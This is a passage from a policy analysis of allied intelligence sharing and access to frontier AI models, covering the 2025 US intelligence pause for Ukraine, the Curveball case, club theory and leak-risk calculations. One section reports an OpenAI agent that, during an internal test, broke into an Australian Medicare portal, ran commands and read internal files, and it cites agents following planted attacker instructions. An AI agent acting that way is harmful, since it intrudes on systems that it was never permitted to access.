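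The American pause on intelligence for Ukraine was much shorter but came in the middle of a war. On 5 March 2025, days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued in the Oval Office, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had stopped sharing intelligence with Kyiv. Reports differed on whether all sharing had stopped or mainly the information Ukraine used to aim strikes. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a platform for commercial images. British newspapers reported that Washington had also told Britain not to pass American intelligence to Ukraine. The United States lifted the pause on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

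That same week, Russian forces retook the town of Sudzha and most of the other land Ukraine had held in Russia's Kursk region. Some Ukrainian officers blamed the pause for their losses. But Russian troops had been closing in on the supply roads for weeks, so the pause probably made an existing problem worse.

New Zealand could refuse to give in because it was at peace. Ukraine needed the intelligence every day and accepted American terms in less than a week. Ukraine also had no permanent place in the American intelligence network, whereas senior officials in Washington defended New Zealand's membership.

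A small country may still be right to accept this dependence. A GCSB paper from before the dispute concluded that New Zealand could never collect all the intelligence it needed. If such a country left the group to avoid a future suspension, it would suffer the same loss immediately. It can make a suspension less likely, or milder, by collecting intelligence that the others would not want to lose.

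The leading member can also restrict its partners' access to AI models, but less selectively than it can restrict intelligence. The NSA could send New Zealand less intelligence and still work with it, whereas the June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off every foreign user on the day it arrived.

### When partners hold back from Washington

The United States also depends on its partners, who have sources, bases and language skills that it lacks. Partners may withhold material if they fear American officials will leak it, distort it for political reasons or use it in operations the partners consider illegal.

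In October 2025 the heads of the Dutch intelligence services, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful with the Americans and sometimes no longer shared information. They said they were watching for the politicisation of intelligence and for human rights violations, and decided case by case what to share. They had also increased their exchanges with a group of other European services.

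The evidence about Britain is weaker. CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported on 11 November 2025 that Britain had stopped giving the United States information about boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. Britain had long helped the US Coast Guard find such boats so that it could stop them and arrest the crews. That September, American forces began destroying boats and killing the people on board, which British officials reportedly considered illegal. The British government did not confirm the report, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called it false.

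Even if CNN was right, the British limit covered one subject in one region, and there is no sign that it disturbed the rest of the exchange. The Dutch heads said they still worked well with American agencies. Members of a close partnership can probably disagree about one operation without endangering the rest of their cooperation.

The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (September 2026) argues that allies are reassessing their intelligence needs and vulnerabilities and moving towards autonomy, and that the United States could lose its place in networks it built. Some evidence supports this. President Macron said in January 2026 that France was supplying two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, whereas a year earlier most of it had come from the United States. Outsiders cannot check his figure, but a shift away from US intelligence is plausible after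 the United States paused its sharing with Ukraine.

Autonomy is expensive, however, and it takes years to build satellites and train linguists. Some of the investment is also compatible with closer ties to Washington. Japan's new intelligence council, for example, will help it manage with less American support and make it a better partner. The Atlantic Council's argument is therefore more convincing about what allies want than about what they can soon do.

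For AI, secretly withholding intelligence could be worse than openly ending cooperation. If Dutch officials doubted what Washington would do with an assessment of Chinese chipmaking, they could leave out the most sensitive part, and American analysts might not realise anything was missing. There is no public sign that the Dutch have a duty, like the one in the 1945 British-American draft, to admit that they are withholding something.

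### Shared error: the case of Iraq

When one person's story reaches several services by different routes, each service may mistake the others' agreement for confirmation. Suppose an analyst believes there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret weapons programme, then receives a report that is four times as likely if the programme exists as if it does not. The chance rises to 50%. Three such reports from independent sources would raise it to 94%, but if all three repeat one person's story, the chance should stay at 50%.

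Something similar happened before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about 100 reports based on it. The Germans did not let American officers question him. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that the American agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons. It also found that their belief in the mobile factories rested almost entirely on Curveball, who later admitted that he had made the story up.

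A second source appeared to support Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that this second source was a fabricator, but his claims still went into the national estimate that October. The agency had not withdrawn his original report, so analysts who missed the warning could keep using it.

The error also affected British assessments. Lord Butler's official review found in July 2004 that an allied service's reports to Britain about Iraqi biological agents were seriously flawed, so Britain no longer had a basis for its assessments that Iraq had recently made such agents. Butler did not name the service, but the source is widely understood to have been Curveball. In Australia, a parliamentary committee reported the same year that nearly all the country's intelligence on Iraqi weapons had come from partners. Australian analysts had been more cautious than the Americans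 and British, but they had little evidence of their own to challenge the main claim.

Canada belongs to the Five Eyes with the United States and Britain, but Alan Barnes, who led the Canadian government's Middle East analysts before the Iraq war, argued in *Getting it Right* (2020) that they had largely avoided the American and British errors about Iraq's weapons. Barnes was judging his own team's work, but his account suggests that analysts who receive the same reports can still reach different conclusions. A larger group might not have done better, because French and German intelligence also suspected that Iraq had kept some forbidden weapons, even though both governments opposed the war.

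Estimates of secret AI programmes have some of the same weaknesses. What the five countries know about an unreleased Chinese model may come from one leaked file or one person in a laboratory. The service with the source has good reason to hide the source's identity, even from partners, so a British analyst might read an American report and an Australian one without learning that both depend on the same leak. When six agency heads signed the June 2026 warning about AI and cyber risk, readers could not tell whether each agency had made its own assessment or all six had relied on the same one.

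Shared testing methods can also spread errors. If several institutes use the same questions, or the same model to mark the answers, they will make the same mistakes. Five governments could agree that a model was safe because they had all used the same automated judge, and the network of testing institutes has already found such judges too lenient.

A released model is easier to check than a suspected weapons factory because a second team can test it too. If the model is open-weight, another institute can download it and check the first one's result without asking for its sources. Outside teams can't do this with secret models, for which intelligence services are most needed.

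Even a good check may come too late or be ignored. In February 2003 UN inspectors visited the site that Curveball had described and found nothing to support his story, but the invasion of Iraq began the following month. When partners assess AI, one inexpensive precaution would be for at least one of them to write its assessment before seeing the others'. Partners could also tell one another when two reports share a source, without naming the source.

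### Blind spots: the Medicare breach

Intelligence alliances mainly watch foreign governments, terrorists and other outsiders, so they are badly placed to notice an accident inside an American company, even when it affects an ally.

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research medical spending in Australia during an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament. The table dates OpenAI's actions in Australian time, so they may appear up to a day later than in the United States.

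| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of old agent runs |
| 25–26 August | The Five Eyes interior ministers meet in Sydney |
| 2 September | Australia's defence minister meets the US vice president and secretary of war in Washington |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
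| 11 September | Staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cyber officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach in New York |

OpenAI is the only organisation known to have been aware of the breach before 10 September. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 84 days between the break-in and the email, and OpenAI knew about the problem for the last 30. The defence minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the email arrived, but later said he did not know what Altman had known at that point.

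No public evidence shows that the American government knew of the breach before Canberra did. *Doorstop, Washington DC* (2026), a transcript of Australian defence minister Marles's remarks after his meetings on 2 September, lists AI among its subjects, but that does not mean anyone there had heard of the breach. A week earlier, the Australian home affairs minister, Tony Burke, had called the Five Eyes the world's "most formidable intelligence sharing security partnership" (*TRANSCRIPT*, 2026). Nothing suggests that Burke's American guest knew of the breach either.

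Washington did know such things could happen. *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials had warned in August that AI agents might accidentally intrude on government systems. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with American government sites. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026), the agents read public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and data from the Census Bureau. It is not clear when OpenAI told those agencies.

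Some specialists thought the Australian government had exaggerated. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that the site's own code sent visitors to an entry point that needed no password. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, could not understand why "an AI agent reading a website" was getting so much attention.

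OpenAI's email, published later, makes that explanation harder to accept. The company told Services Australia that its model had found a way to run instructions on the server, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or personal information. The breach seems to have been real but minor. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the breach as "not super-sophisticated".

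It would be unfair to blame the Five Eyes for missing this, because the NSA should not be reading an American company's internal logs, and most Americans would object if it did. But some of the agents' activity was publicly visible. Martin reports that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory without access to secret intelligence, used public records to trace agents probing the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare in May and June. It linked them to groups of agents previously attributed to OpenAI.

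Australia received no known warning through the alliance, and its own defences did not alert it to the breach. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

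A law that required companies to report such incidents would have helped Australia more than closer intelligence ties. Stone argues for a legal duty because the company holds almost all the evidence a victim needs. The Australian government is considering one, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and accepted that it should have sent a partial warning sooner.

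Australia would also have to handle warnings better. The email took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. The country's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach any sooner, despite its May agreement with the British. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that Albanese promised "legal consequences", although it was unclear what they would be.

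The outcome might have been different if a hostile state had used the same flaw, because the NSA or a partner could have seen the attack in its normal work and warned Canberra through an established channel. The Medicare case is evidence only about accidents inside companies, but such accidents do not seem rare, judging by the number of organisations that OpenAI contacted.

### What excluded countries do instead

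Countries that cannot count on a place in the group can use models that nobody can switch off, build their own, or bargain with several powers at once. Many already do some of this, but it is harder to show that they do it because they are excluded.

Open-weight models offer the quickest protection. A government that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides later. But it has no guarantee of receiving the next version, and it has to check the model's safety itself. CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. That result is a good reason to test a foreign model before using it, but it comes from an American agency and concerns a model that is now old, so it is weak evidence about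 the Chinese models of late 2026.

National models cost more and usually perform worse than frontier models. South Korea chose five teams to develop them in August 2025, and Swiss universities released an open model called Apertus the following month. Both projects began well before the American restrictions of 2026, so the restrictions cannot have caused them. Governments also want national models for other reasons, such as supporting their own languages and industries.

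Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies the bargaining strategy of South Korea, Singapore and India. She calls them "technological swing states" because they have both technical ability and room to manoeuvre between the United States and China. In her account, such states delay commitments, side with different powers on different subjects and act as go-betweens. They can act as go-betweens because the great powers cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI. A country that both trusted could audit or certify systems for them.

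There is good evidence that countries work with more than one set of partners. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica but builds on a Chinese model, and Kenya has joined both the network of testing institutes and WAICO. It is less certain that any country can act as a broker on security, since none is known to certify frontier models for both Washington and Beijing.

The most detailed forecast is Leicht's essay *Cut Off*, written after Anthropic limited access to the first Mythos model, when it was still unclear what the US government would do. Leicht predicted that access to the best models would become scarce and selective for three reasons. Developers would fear misuse and copying. They would also lack the computing power to serve everyone, because each additional user of a frontier model costs far more to serve than an additional user of ordinary software. The US government would restrict access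 for security reasons, then use access as leverage in unrelated disputes.

Part of this soon came true when the US government restricted access for foreigners that summer. The prediction about leverage remains unproven for AI models. The same administration showed it was willing to use intelligence as leverage when it paused sharing with Ukraine, but there is no public evidence that it offered an ally a model in return for a trade concession.

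Leicht doubts that middle powers can build frontier systems themselves and suggests that they instead offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in exchange for a contractual guarantee of access to the companies' systems. A company that broke the guarantee would be left with an expensive data centre and no power to run it. If the US government forced a company to break the guarantee, the company would have a strong reason to lobby against the restriction.

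This would give an ally more influence, but not a firm guarantee. A company has to obey an American export order whatever its contracts promise, and the host country would hurt itself by turning off a data centre that its own hospitals and banks used. The bargain would work best against a company tempted to favour richer customers. It would offer less protection in a security emergency, when the White House might care little about a company's losses.

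Members of the group have reason to worry when a country hedges, even if hedging does not make that country much safer. A country that runs its ministries on Chinese software is harder to include in secret projects later. But a government may have started hedging only because it was excluded, and the group can encourage more hedging by treating every precaution as disloyalty.

### Who oversees shared intelligence?

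Parliaments, courts and inspectors can usually examine only their own country's services. When one country shares a report with another, the sender's overseers may not see how the recipient uses it, and the recipient's overseers may be unable to check how the sender obtained it. The third-party rule further limits oversight where governments treat their own overseers as third parties.

New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Brendan Horsley, described an extreme example in March 2024. From 2013 to 2020, the Government Communications Security Bureau hosted a foreign partner's signals intelligence system that could support military operations. The agency had not told its minister. Horsley found that the agency could not be sure the partner had always used the system in line with New Zealand's law and interests. The system stopped running because its equipment failed, not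 because of a government review or decision.

Partners can also help a service get around its own courts, or at least avoid difficult questions from them. In 2013 Canada's Federal Court found that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, when applying for warrants to monitor Canadians abroad, had failed to tell it that the service planned to ask other Five Eyes agencies to help intercept their communications. A judge who approves surveillance by one country's agency may not have agreed to let agencies from four other countries take part.

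AI could make these checks harder. Suppose the NSA uses a model to search data shared by five countries, and the model flags a New Zealander as a security risk. An inspector in Wellington would want to know how often the model is wrong and whether a person reviewed the result. The NSA would have no duty to answer, and the company that built the model might treat the information as a trade secret.

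The intelligence services have a fair argument for limiting who sees shared material, because a leak by an inspector would do as much damage as any other leak. But inspectors are few and already read their own services' secrets, so letting them see shared material too would probably add little risk.

Overseers have begun to work together through the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, where they compare methods and discuss common concerns. The council's charter allows them to explore cooperation on reviews where their laws permit, but they are not publicly known to have jointly investigated an exchange of intelligence.

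From 2015, the intelligence oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland each examined how their own country's services exchanged data about foreign fighters. In November 2018, in a joint statement on their findings, they warned that oversight could fall behind as the services cooperated more closely. They also asked for fewer secrecy barriers between overseers. They could not show one another classified details, so none of them could follow a piece of data from the service that collected it to the one that used it.

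## How large should a group be, and what can it offer partners outside it?

The best size for a group depends on what governments are sharing about AI security. Advice on protecting AI systems is most useful when everyone can read it, and an urgent warning can go to dozens of countries at little risk. A method of collecting intelligence, or a copy of a model's weights, is safer when very few governments have it. A small group can therefore keep its most sensitive exchanges to itself and still offer outsiders warnings, places in individual projects and notice of decisions that affect them. But most of these offers would leave the core members, especially the United States, less free to act alone.

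### Clubs, small numbers and betrayal

The standard theory of group size comes from economics. Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, considered a group of identical people who share a swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone's dues but makes the pool more crowded. Suppose the pool costs $1,200 a year. A seventh member cuts each person's share from $200 to $171, a saving of $29, but a twentieth saves each of the others only about $3. The club should stop growing when the saving no longer makes up for the crowding. In Buchanan's notation, this happens when

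u_N / u_r = f_N / f_r

The left side is what one more member is worth to an existing member, measured in money. The right side is the change in the existing member's costs. Both are normally negative, because a newcomer makes the pool less pleasant but cheaper for existing members.

The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains that the best number of members depends on the size of a club's pool, so the club has to settle both together. The best number also depends on the type of good, and a pair of shoes, for example, suits one person. Buchanan concluded that any group of finite size is too small for a good that loses nothing when more people use it. Public advice on AI security is close to being such a good.

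Buchanan restricted the theory to people who join for economic reasons, not for companionship. This limits how well it applies to the Five Eyes, since some historians think New Zealand was admitted partly as a courtesy to an old Dominion.

Small groups may also find it easier to make members contribute. *James Buchanan* (Marciano, 2021) traces Buchanan's view that people in a small group adapt to what the others do, whereas people in a large group take the others' behaviour as given and have little reason to contribute. In a group of five intelligence services, each can notice when another stops contributing, but in a group of 32, one could use the others' reports for years without sharing its own.

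Cooperation among a few states is often called "minilateralism", a word that *New Multilateralism* (2021) traces to the scholar Miles Kahler in 1992. The journalist Moisés Naím made it popular in 2009. His *Minilateralism* urged governments to stop seeking agreement among nearly 200 countries and bring together the smallest number that could make the most difference to a problem. For climate change he put that number at about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gases.

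Naím's argument for small groups only partly supports the Five Eyes. He chose countries for their importance to a problem, whether or not they trusted one another, and his group of 21 for nuclear proliferation included all the nuclear powers. By the same test, a group to control the supply of advanced AI chips would need the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and probably Germany. Of these, only the United States is in the Five Eyes. A group to limit dangerous uses of frontier models would need to include China. Naím also wanted small agreements to stay open to any country willing to follow their rules, and an intelligence alliance cannot be that open.

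Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009) argued that the debate over minilateralism had almost entirely ignored questions of law and norms. These questions matter a good deal to outsiders, who may have to live with decisions they had no part in making.

Partners in intelligence sharing can also cheat without anyone noticing. Walsh lists the ways in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (2007). A sender can invent a report, withhold a true one or exaggerate how good its source is. A recipient can pass a report to a third country, or unknowingly employ a spy who does. A victim who does find out can hardly complain in public without revealing what the two had shared.

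Walsh describes five defences. Partners can share only on subjects where their interests align, and can define exactly what each owes the other. They can monitor each other, for example by asking for the raw material behind a conclusion. They can threaten penalties, such as cutting off money or intelligence. A strong state can also reshape a partner's services by training, funding and reorganising them.

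The last three defences tend to put one state in charge. The junior partner accepts supervision in exchange for intelligence, aid or protection. The leading state has to show that it will not exploit its position, and can do so by relying on the junior partner for part of the work.

In the early Cold War, American officials worried that West German intelligence officers might be open to blackmail over their Nazi past. The Americans worked with these officers anyway, but set their priorities, paid much of their budget and secretly monitored them. Britain got looser terms because Washington trusted it more. Few governments would now accept what West Germany accepted under occupation. Still, the case is evidence that states can cooperate despite limited trust if the junior partner agrees to be checked.

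### How the risk of a leak grows

An illustrative calculation helps to separate the risk of leaks from the other reasons for staying small. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of leaking a shared secret in any year, independently of the others. No public data support that figure, which serves only to show the pattern. Each member keeps the secret with a probability of 0.98, so the chance of at least one leak among n members is

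1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

The table gives results for groups the size of the Five Eyes, the Fourteen Eyes and NATO, and for a sixth member. The results are based on a risk that stays constant over time.

| Members | Leak within two weeks | Leak within one year | Leak within ten years | Added to the one-year risk by the last member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.6% | 64% | 1.8 points |
| 6 | 0.5% | 11.4% | 70% | 1.8 points |
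| 14 | 1.1% | 24.6% | 94% | 1.5 points |
| 32 | 2.5% | 47.6% | 99.8% | 1.1 points |

Each new member raises the risk of a leak, but by less than the one before. The sixth adds 1.8 percentage points to the one-year risk, and the thirty-second adds 1.1. A new member's leak adds harm only if nobody else has already leaked the secret, and in a larger group somebody is more likely to have done so.

Something similar helped the British-American partnership survive the discovery of Soviet spies in both countries. Walsh argues that the additional loss from a spy in London was modest, because Moscow could get some of the same secrets from its agents in the United States.

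Leak risk alone therefore does not determine a best size. Suppose a leak would cause a group a loss of 100 units and each new member would bring intelligence worth 1.5 units. A sixth member would not be worth admitting, because it would add 1.8 units of expected loss. A sixteenth would be, because the added loss would by then be just below 1.5 units. Expanding from five members directly to 32 would bring in 40.5 units of intelligence and add 38 units of expected loss. A group that judged candidates one at a time would stay at five, although it would do slightly better with 32. Real groups do not behave like this, so something else must limit their size.

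The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a hostile service will look for the member with the weakest security, and one stolen technique may work against several members at once. Counting countries is also crude, because individual people leak secrets. The United States has far more officials with access to secrets than New Zealand does, so it may well be the more likely source of a leak. Webb reviewed Walsh's later book, *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, in a CIA journal and asked whether partners might find Washington untrustworthy after WikiLeaks published masses of US documents.

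### Why groups stay small anyway

A group tends to admit the countries it trusts most first, so later candidates often have weaker security. If the sixth member had a 10% yearly chance of leaking instead of 2%, it would add 9 percentage points to the one-year risk, slightly more than adding five members at 2% would. Under these assumptions, a candidate's security matters far more than whether the group has five members or six.

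Each new member also tends to add less than the last. Walsh explains that partners gain most when they specialise, so that each covers what the other cannot. A fifteenth service that reads the same foreign broadcasts as the first 14 adds little. However, a member's value depends heavily on the subject. The Dutch might be the fifteenth member of a general intelligence group but the second most useful source on Chinese chipmaking equipment. E-International Relations also argues from the Curveball case that more reports do not always improve judgement.

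A third limit is that existing members may share less as the number of readers grows. A service might give partners its best reports only while the yearly risk of a leak stays below 10%. On the figures above, it would share them with a group of five, where the risk is 9.6%, but not with a group of six. A sixth member would receive nothing sensitive from that service, and the other members would lose the reports they used to get. Walsh found signs of this caution in the European Union, whose members exchanged more finished analysis than raw intelligence. They feared that others would hold back reports or pass them on.

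Releasability markings can prevent much of that loss. A service in a group of 32 can still mark its most sensitive reports for only four members. Group size matters most when members get access automatically, as they largely do in the Five Eyes' routine exchange. A government considering enlargement should therefore ask which reports a new member would receive without requesting them.

Even full members do not see all of their partners' intelligence. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) proposed that the United States stop applying its NOFORN marking, which bars release to foreign nationals, to Five Eyes representatives who work inside American intelligence agencies. Adding members to the group would do little to help representatives who already work in these agencies but cannot read some of their reports.

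### What can travel widely and what cannot

The four kinds of sharing differ in how long the information must stay secret and how much harm one lost copy does. Public guidance contains no secrets, so sharing it more widely does no harm, and doing so also protects the countries that wrote it from attacks through careless suppliers abroad.

A group should split up its intelligence about AI, releasing warnings widely but keeping the method behind each one with the service that developed it, or with the few partners that help to run it. A warning that a hostile service is exploiting a particular software flaw is sensitive only until the repair is installed. If that takes two weeks, the illustrative chance of a leak among 32 countries is 2.5%, a small risk to take to protect them all. The method that produced the warning may have to stay secret for a decade, and over that period a leak becomes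 more likely than not even among five countries, and nearly certain among 32.

Access to a frontier model varies in the same way. When people use a model on the developer's servers, the crowding is closer to that of Buchanan's swimming pool, since each additional user takes up computing power. This was one of the White House's objections in April 2026 to giving 70 more organisations access to Mythos. With the weights, each additional site that holds a copy adds a lasting danger, because nobody can recall a stolen copy and a thief could remove its safeguards.

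Military AI falls in between. Software that recognises submarines helps only countries with suitable aircraft and sensors, which limits which countries would benefit from joining, even before members consider security. Partners can also share test results or a finished product and withhold the recordings used to train the model. But the recipient will then find it harder to improve the software later, because retraining it requires suitable data.

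### Designs for partners outside the core

Sanitised reports are the easiest thing to offer, since they take only some of the originating service's staff time. The recipient often has to take the conclusion on trust, but it can check some AI warnings itself. If the Five Eyes told Brazil that a model had found a flaw in a named program, Brazilian engineers could examine the program, but they would have no similar way to check an estimate of how good an unreleased Chinese model is.

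Shareable versions of a report reach partners faster if the writers plan for them from the start. Corbett and Danoy recommend that allies set joint requirements for what they collect and make more use of open sources, meaning material that anyone can lawfully obtain. An agency that knows in advance that Japan will need a report can keep the secret parts separate, but setting requirements jointly gives it less control over its own priorities.

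Entry by project, as Japan has had with AUKUS, applies the first two of Walsh's defences because it limits sharing to a defined subject on which the parties' interests agree. The core members share control of one project with the partner, which gives up any claim to the rest. This is a sensible way to begin with a country whose security is still improving. However, the partner has to negotiate again for every project and may never develop the routines that make the core work. A country that has done well in two or three projects could reasonably ask for automatic entry to the next one in the same field.

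Published criteria would help countries and companies that now have to guess why they are waiting for a model. In the G7 talks of June 2026, governments had not settled what a "trusted partner" was. It could be a country or a company, according to a diplomatic source in The Jerusalem Post (2026). RUSI distinguishes between governments, independent evaluators who test a model's safety, and defenders who use it to repair their own systems. These users need different rules because an evaluator may need a version with fewer safeguards, while a defender such as a hospital mainly needs help finding and fixing flaws.

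The most developed plan of this sort is European. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promised a "Blueprint" for access to models with advanced cyber abilities, due in the last quarter of 2026. It is to contain:

- criteria for each type of organisation, from EU institutions to operators of critical infrastructure;
- security conditions that users must meet;
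- a way for developers to tell European bodies early about planned access programmes;
- measures to take if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access.

The Blueprint will only be guidance. Its security conditions may be the most useful part, because an American official who doubts that a Spanish power company can protect its account could check the company against them.

The Commission's outline does not mention an appeal, which secrecy makes difficult but not impossible. American agencies already have to give written reasons when they refuse to release intelligence. A similar procedure for models could let an allied government see why it was refused, correct mistakes and apply again, with a small panel of security-cleared reviewers to settle disputes. Applicants would have to allow inspections of their security. The United States would lose some discretion, including the ability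 to quietly favour one ally over another. Giving this up may be the hardest concession to obtain from an administration that treats frontier models as what Axios calls "new instruments of American influence".

Notice before a cut-off would matter most to defenders who depend on a model every day. European governments have long complained about decisions made without them. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that allies criticised two major American subsidy laws, the Chips and Science Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, for a lack of prior consultation. It would be reasonable to promise, say, 30 days' notice of a policy change, such as a new rule on who may use a class of models.

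Promising public notice before suspending access to a model would be a mistake in an emergency, because criminals who had found a way past its safeguards would hurry to use it while they could. The United States could instead suspend general access at once, inform allied governments in confidence, give written reasons within a few days and keep the model running for defenders it has already approved. In June 2026 Anthropic could not have kept the model running for those defenders, because it had no reliable way to separate foreign users from Americans. Partners who want protection from a sudden cut-off would therefore have to register and verify their users in advance, and give up some privacy.

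Alerts about accidents should go to whoever is affected, whatever group they belong to. Australia is in both the Five Eyes and AUKUS, yet it learned of the Medicare breach from a company's email 84 days after the event. A better rule would require the developer to notify the affected country within a short, fixed time of discovering the intrusion. This first notice would give the time, the system involved and what the agent did, and the developer could explain the causes later. Only the affected country should receive the technical details of a flaw until engineers have repaired it, after which everyone who uses the same software should get them.

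Developers would give up the choice of when to admit a mistake. Governments would need a contact point monitored at all hours, unlike the public inbox that OpenAI used. The United States would have to accept that its companies may warn a foreign government before American agencies finish their own review. It would probably also have to write the reporting duty into American law, because a small country may struggle to enforce its own reporting law against a company with no staff or assets there.

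### An allied partnership to build frontier AI

Under each of these designs, American companies keep the models. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, instead proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the US government, its allies and leading companies form a partnership to build very large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. Possible members include Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, but Belfield does not name New Zealand.

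The partners would begin with a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips for it in advance. If it succeeded, they would build larger clusters and later absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership for a set period. In the last phase, the partnership could show rivals some evidence about its training runs to reassure them that it was not preparing a surprise.

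Belfield compares this plan with leaving frontier AI to companies or to a single national project, and ranks the three on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race with rivals and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and the paper does not try to resolve what it calls a major debate.

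Cost sharing is the part of the plan that best fits Buchanan's theory, and unlike the risk of leaks, it can set a limit on membership. Belfield expected a leading cluster to need hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Suppose the members divide $300 billion equally, and a leak in the first year would cost each of them $200 billion. With the same 2% risk as before, a sixth member saves each of the others $10 billion and adds $3.6 billion to each one's expected loss. The ninth still brings a small net gain, the tenth roughly breaks even, and each one after that costs the others more than it saves them. Different figures would change the limit, but there would usually be one, because the savings from each new member shrink much faster than the added risk does.

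The model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and several allies help to pay for. Its three tiers of partners differ in how much they contribute, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. More important for allies, an F-35 sits on its owner's airfield after delivery, whereas the partnership's clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. An order like that of June 2026 could therefore cut off partners who had paid for the clusters.

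Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions and to notify or consult its partners, because consensus or voting could cause deadlock or leave it outvoted. Partners could object and ultimately withdraw, but withdrawal is a weak threat once the money has been spent on buildings in another country. The paper includes a cautionary example from the Second World War, when Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project and the United States then denied them access to the bomb.

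The same paper also describes "multiparty control", which could give partners more protection. AI chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key, so each ally would have a veto. But engineers still have to develop such chips, and a veto over training would not guarantee that allies could use the finished model. For that, they would need a separate agreement listing the uses nobody could suspend, such as defending hospitals and power grids.

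Allies have some bargaining power because several make equipment and chips the project would need. Belfield suggests they could threaten to build a rival project without the United States, but admits this would be second-best. The East Asian allies could hardly carry out that threat, because they depend on American military protection against China. Threatening early on to delay supplies might be more credible than waiting and then threatening to leave.

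Every side would make large sacrifices. Allies would pay tens of billions of dollars each and might have to close their own national projects. The United States would give up exclusive access to the most capable models. Companies would lose much of their independence, and their staff would face intrusive vetting and work in windowless secure rooms without personal phones. Many government sites admit only citizens, which would exclude allied engineers from a project their taxpayers had funded.

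A group of states has little reason yet to pool money for training frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still training them as separate companies in late 2026. Belfield's case for pooling money becomes strong only if training costs more than such companies can raise.

### A transatlantic working group

The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank that works on relations with Europe, makes a more modest proposal in *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, written after the June order. It suggests a transatlantic working group on frontier AI in which governments would settle disputes over export controls before they caused a crisis. The group would build on a planned agreement between the United States and the EU to recognise each other's cyber security rules, and on existing forums such as Pax Silica. It would go further than the regular dialogue the two sides were already discussing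 in July 2026, because it would have a specific job.

The idea has some support in industry. According to the German Marshall Fund, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked G7 leaders in June to create a US-led coalition with binding rules on access to advanced models, chip exports and shared risks. An agreed procedure would also benefit the companies by making it less likely that a sudden order would close their foreign business.

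The case for a new body is that the older export control groups are too slow. They have many members, decide by consensus and take a long time to update their lists, while a frontier model can be out of date within months. The German Marshall Fund also argues that the United States needs its partners, because credible controls on frontier AI depend on the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines.

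That argument suggests a different membership from the one proposed. Japan and South Korea are among the countries that the German Marshall Fund calls crucial, but neither is transatlantic. A group built around a US-EU agreement would also leave the place of Britain and Canada uncertain. The EU and the United States could start alone on disputes over access, but they would need the East Asian producers from the beginning to agree on chip controls.

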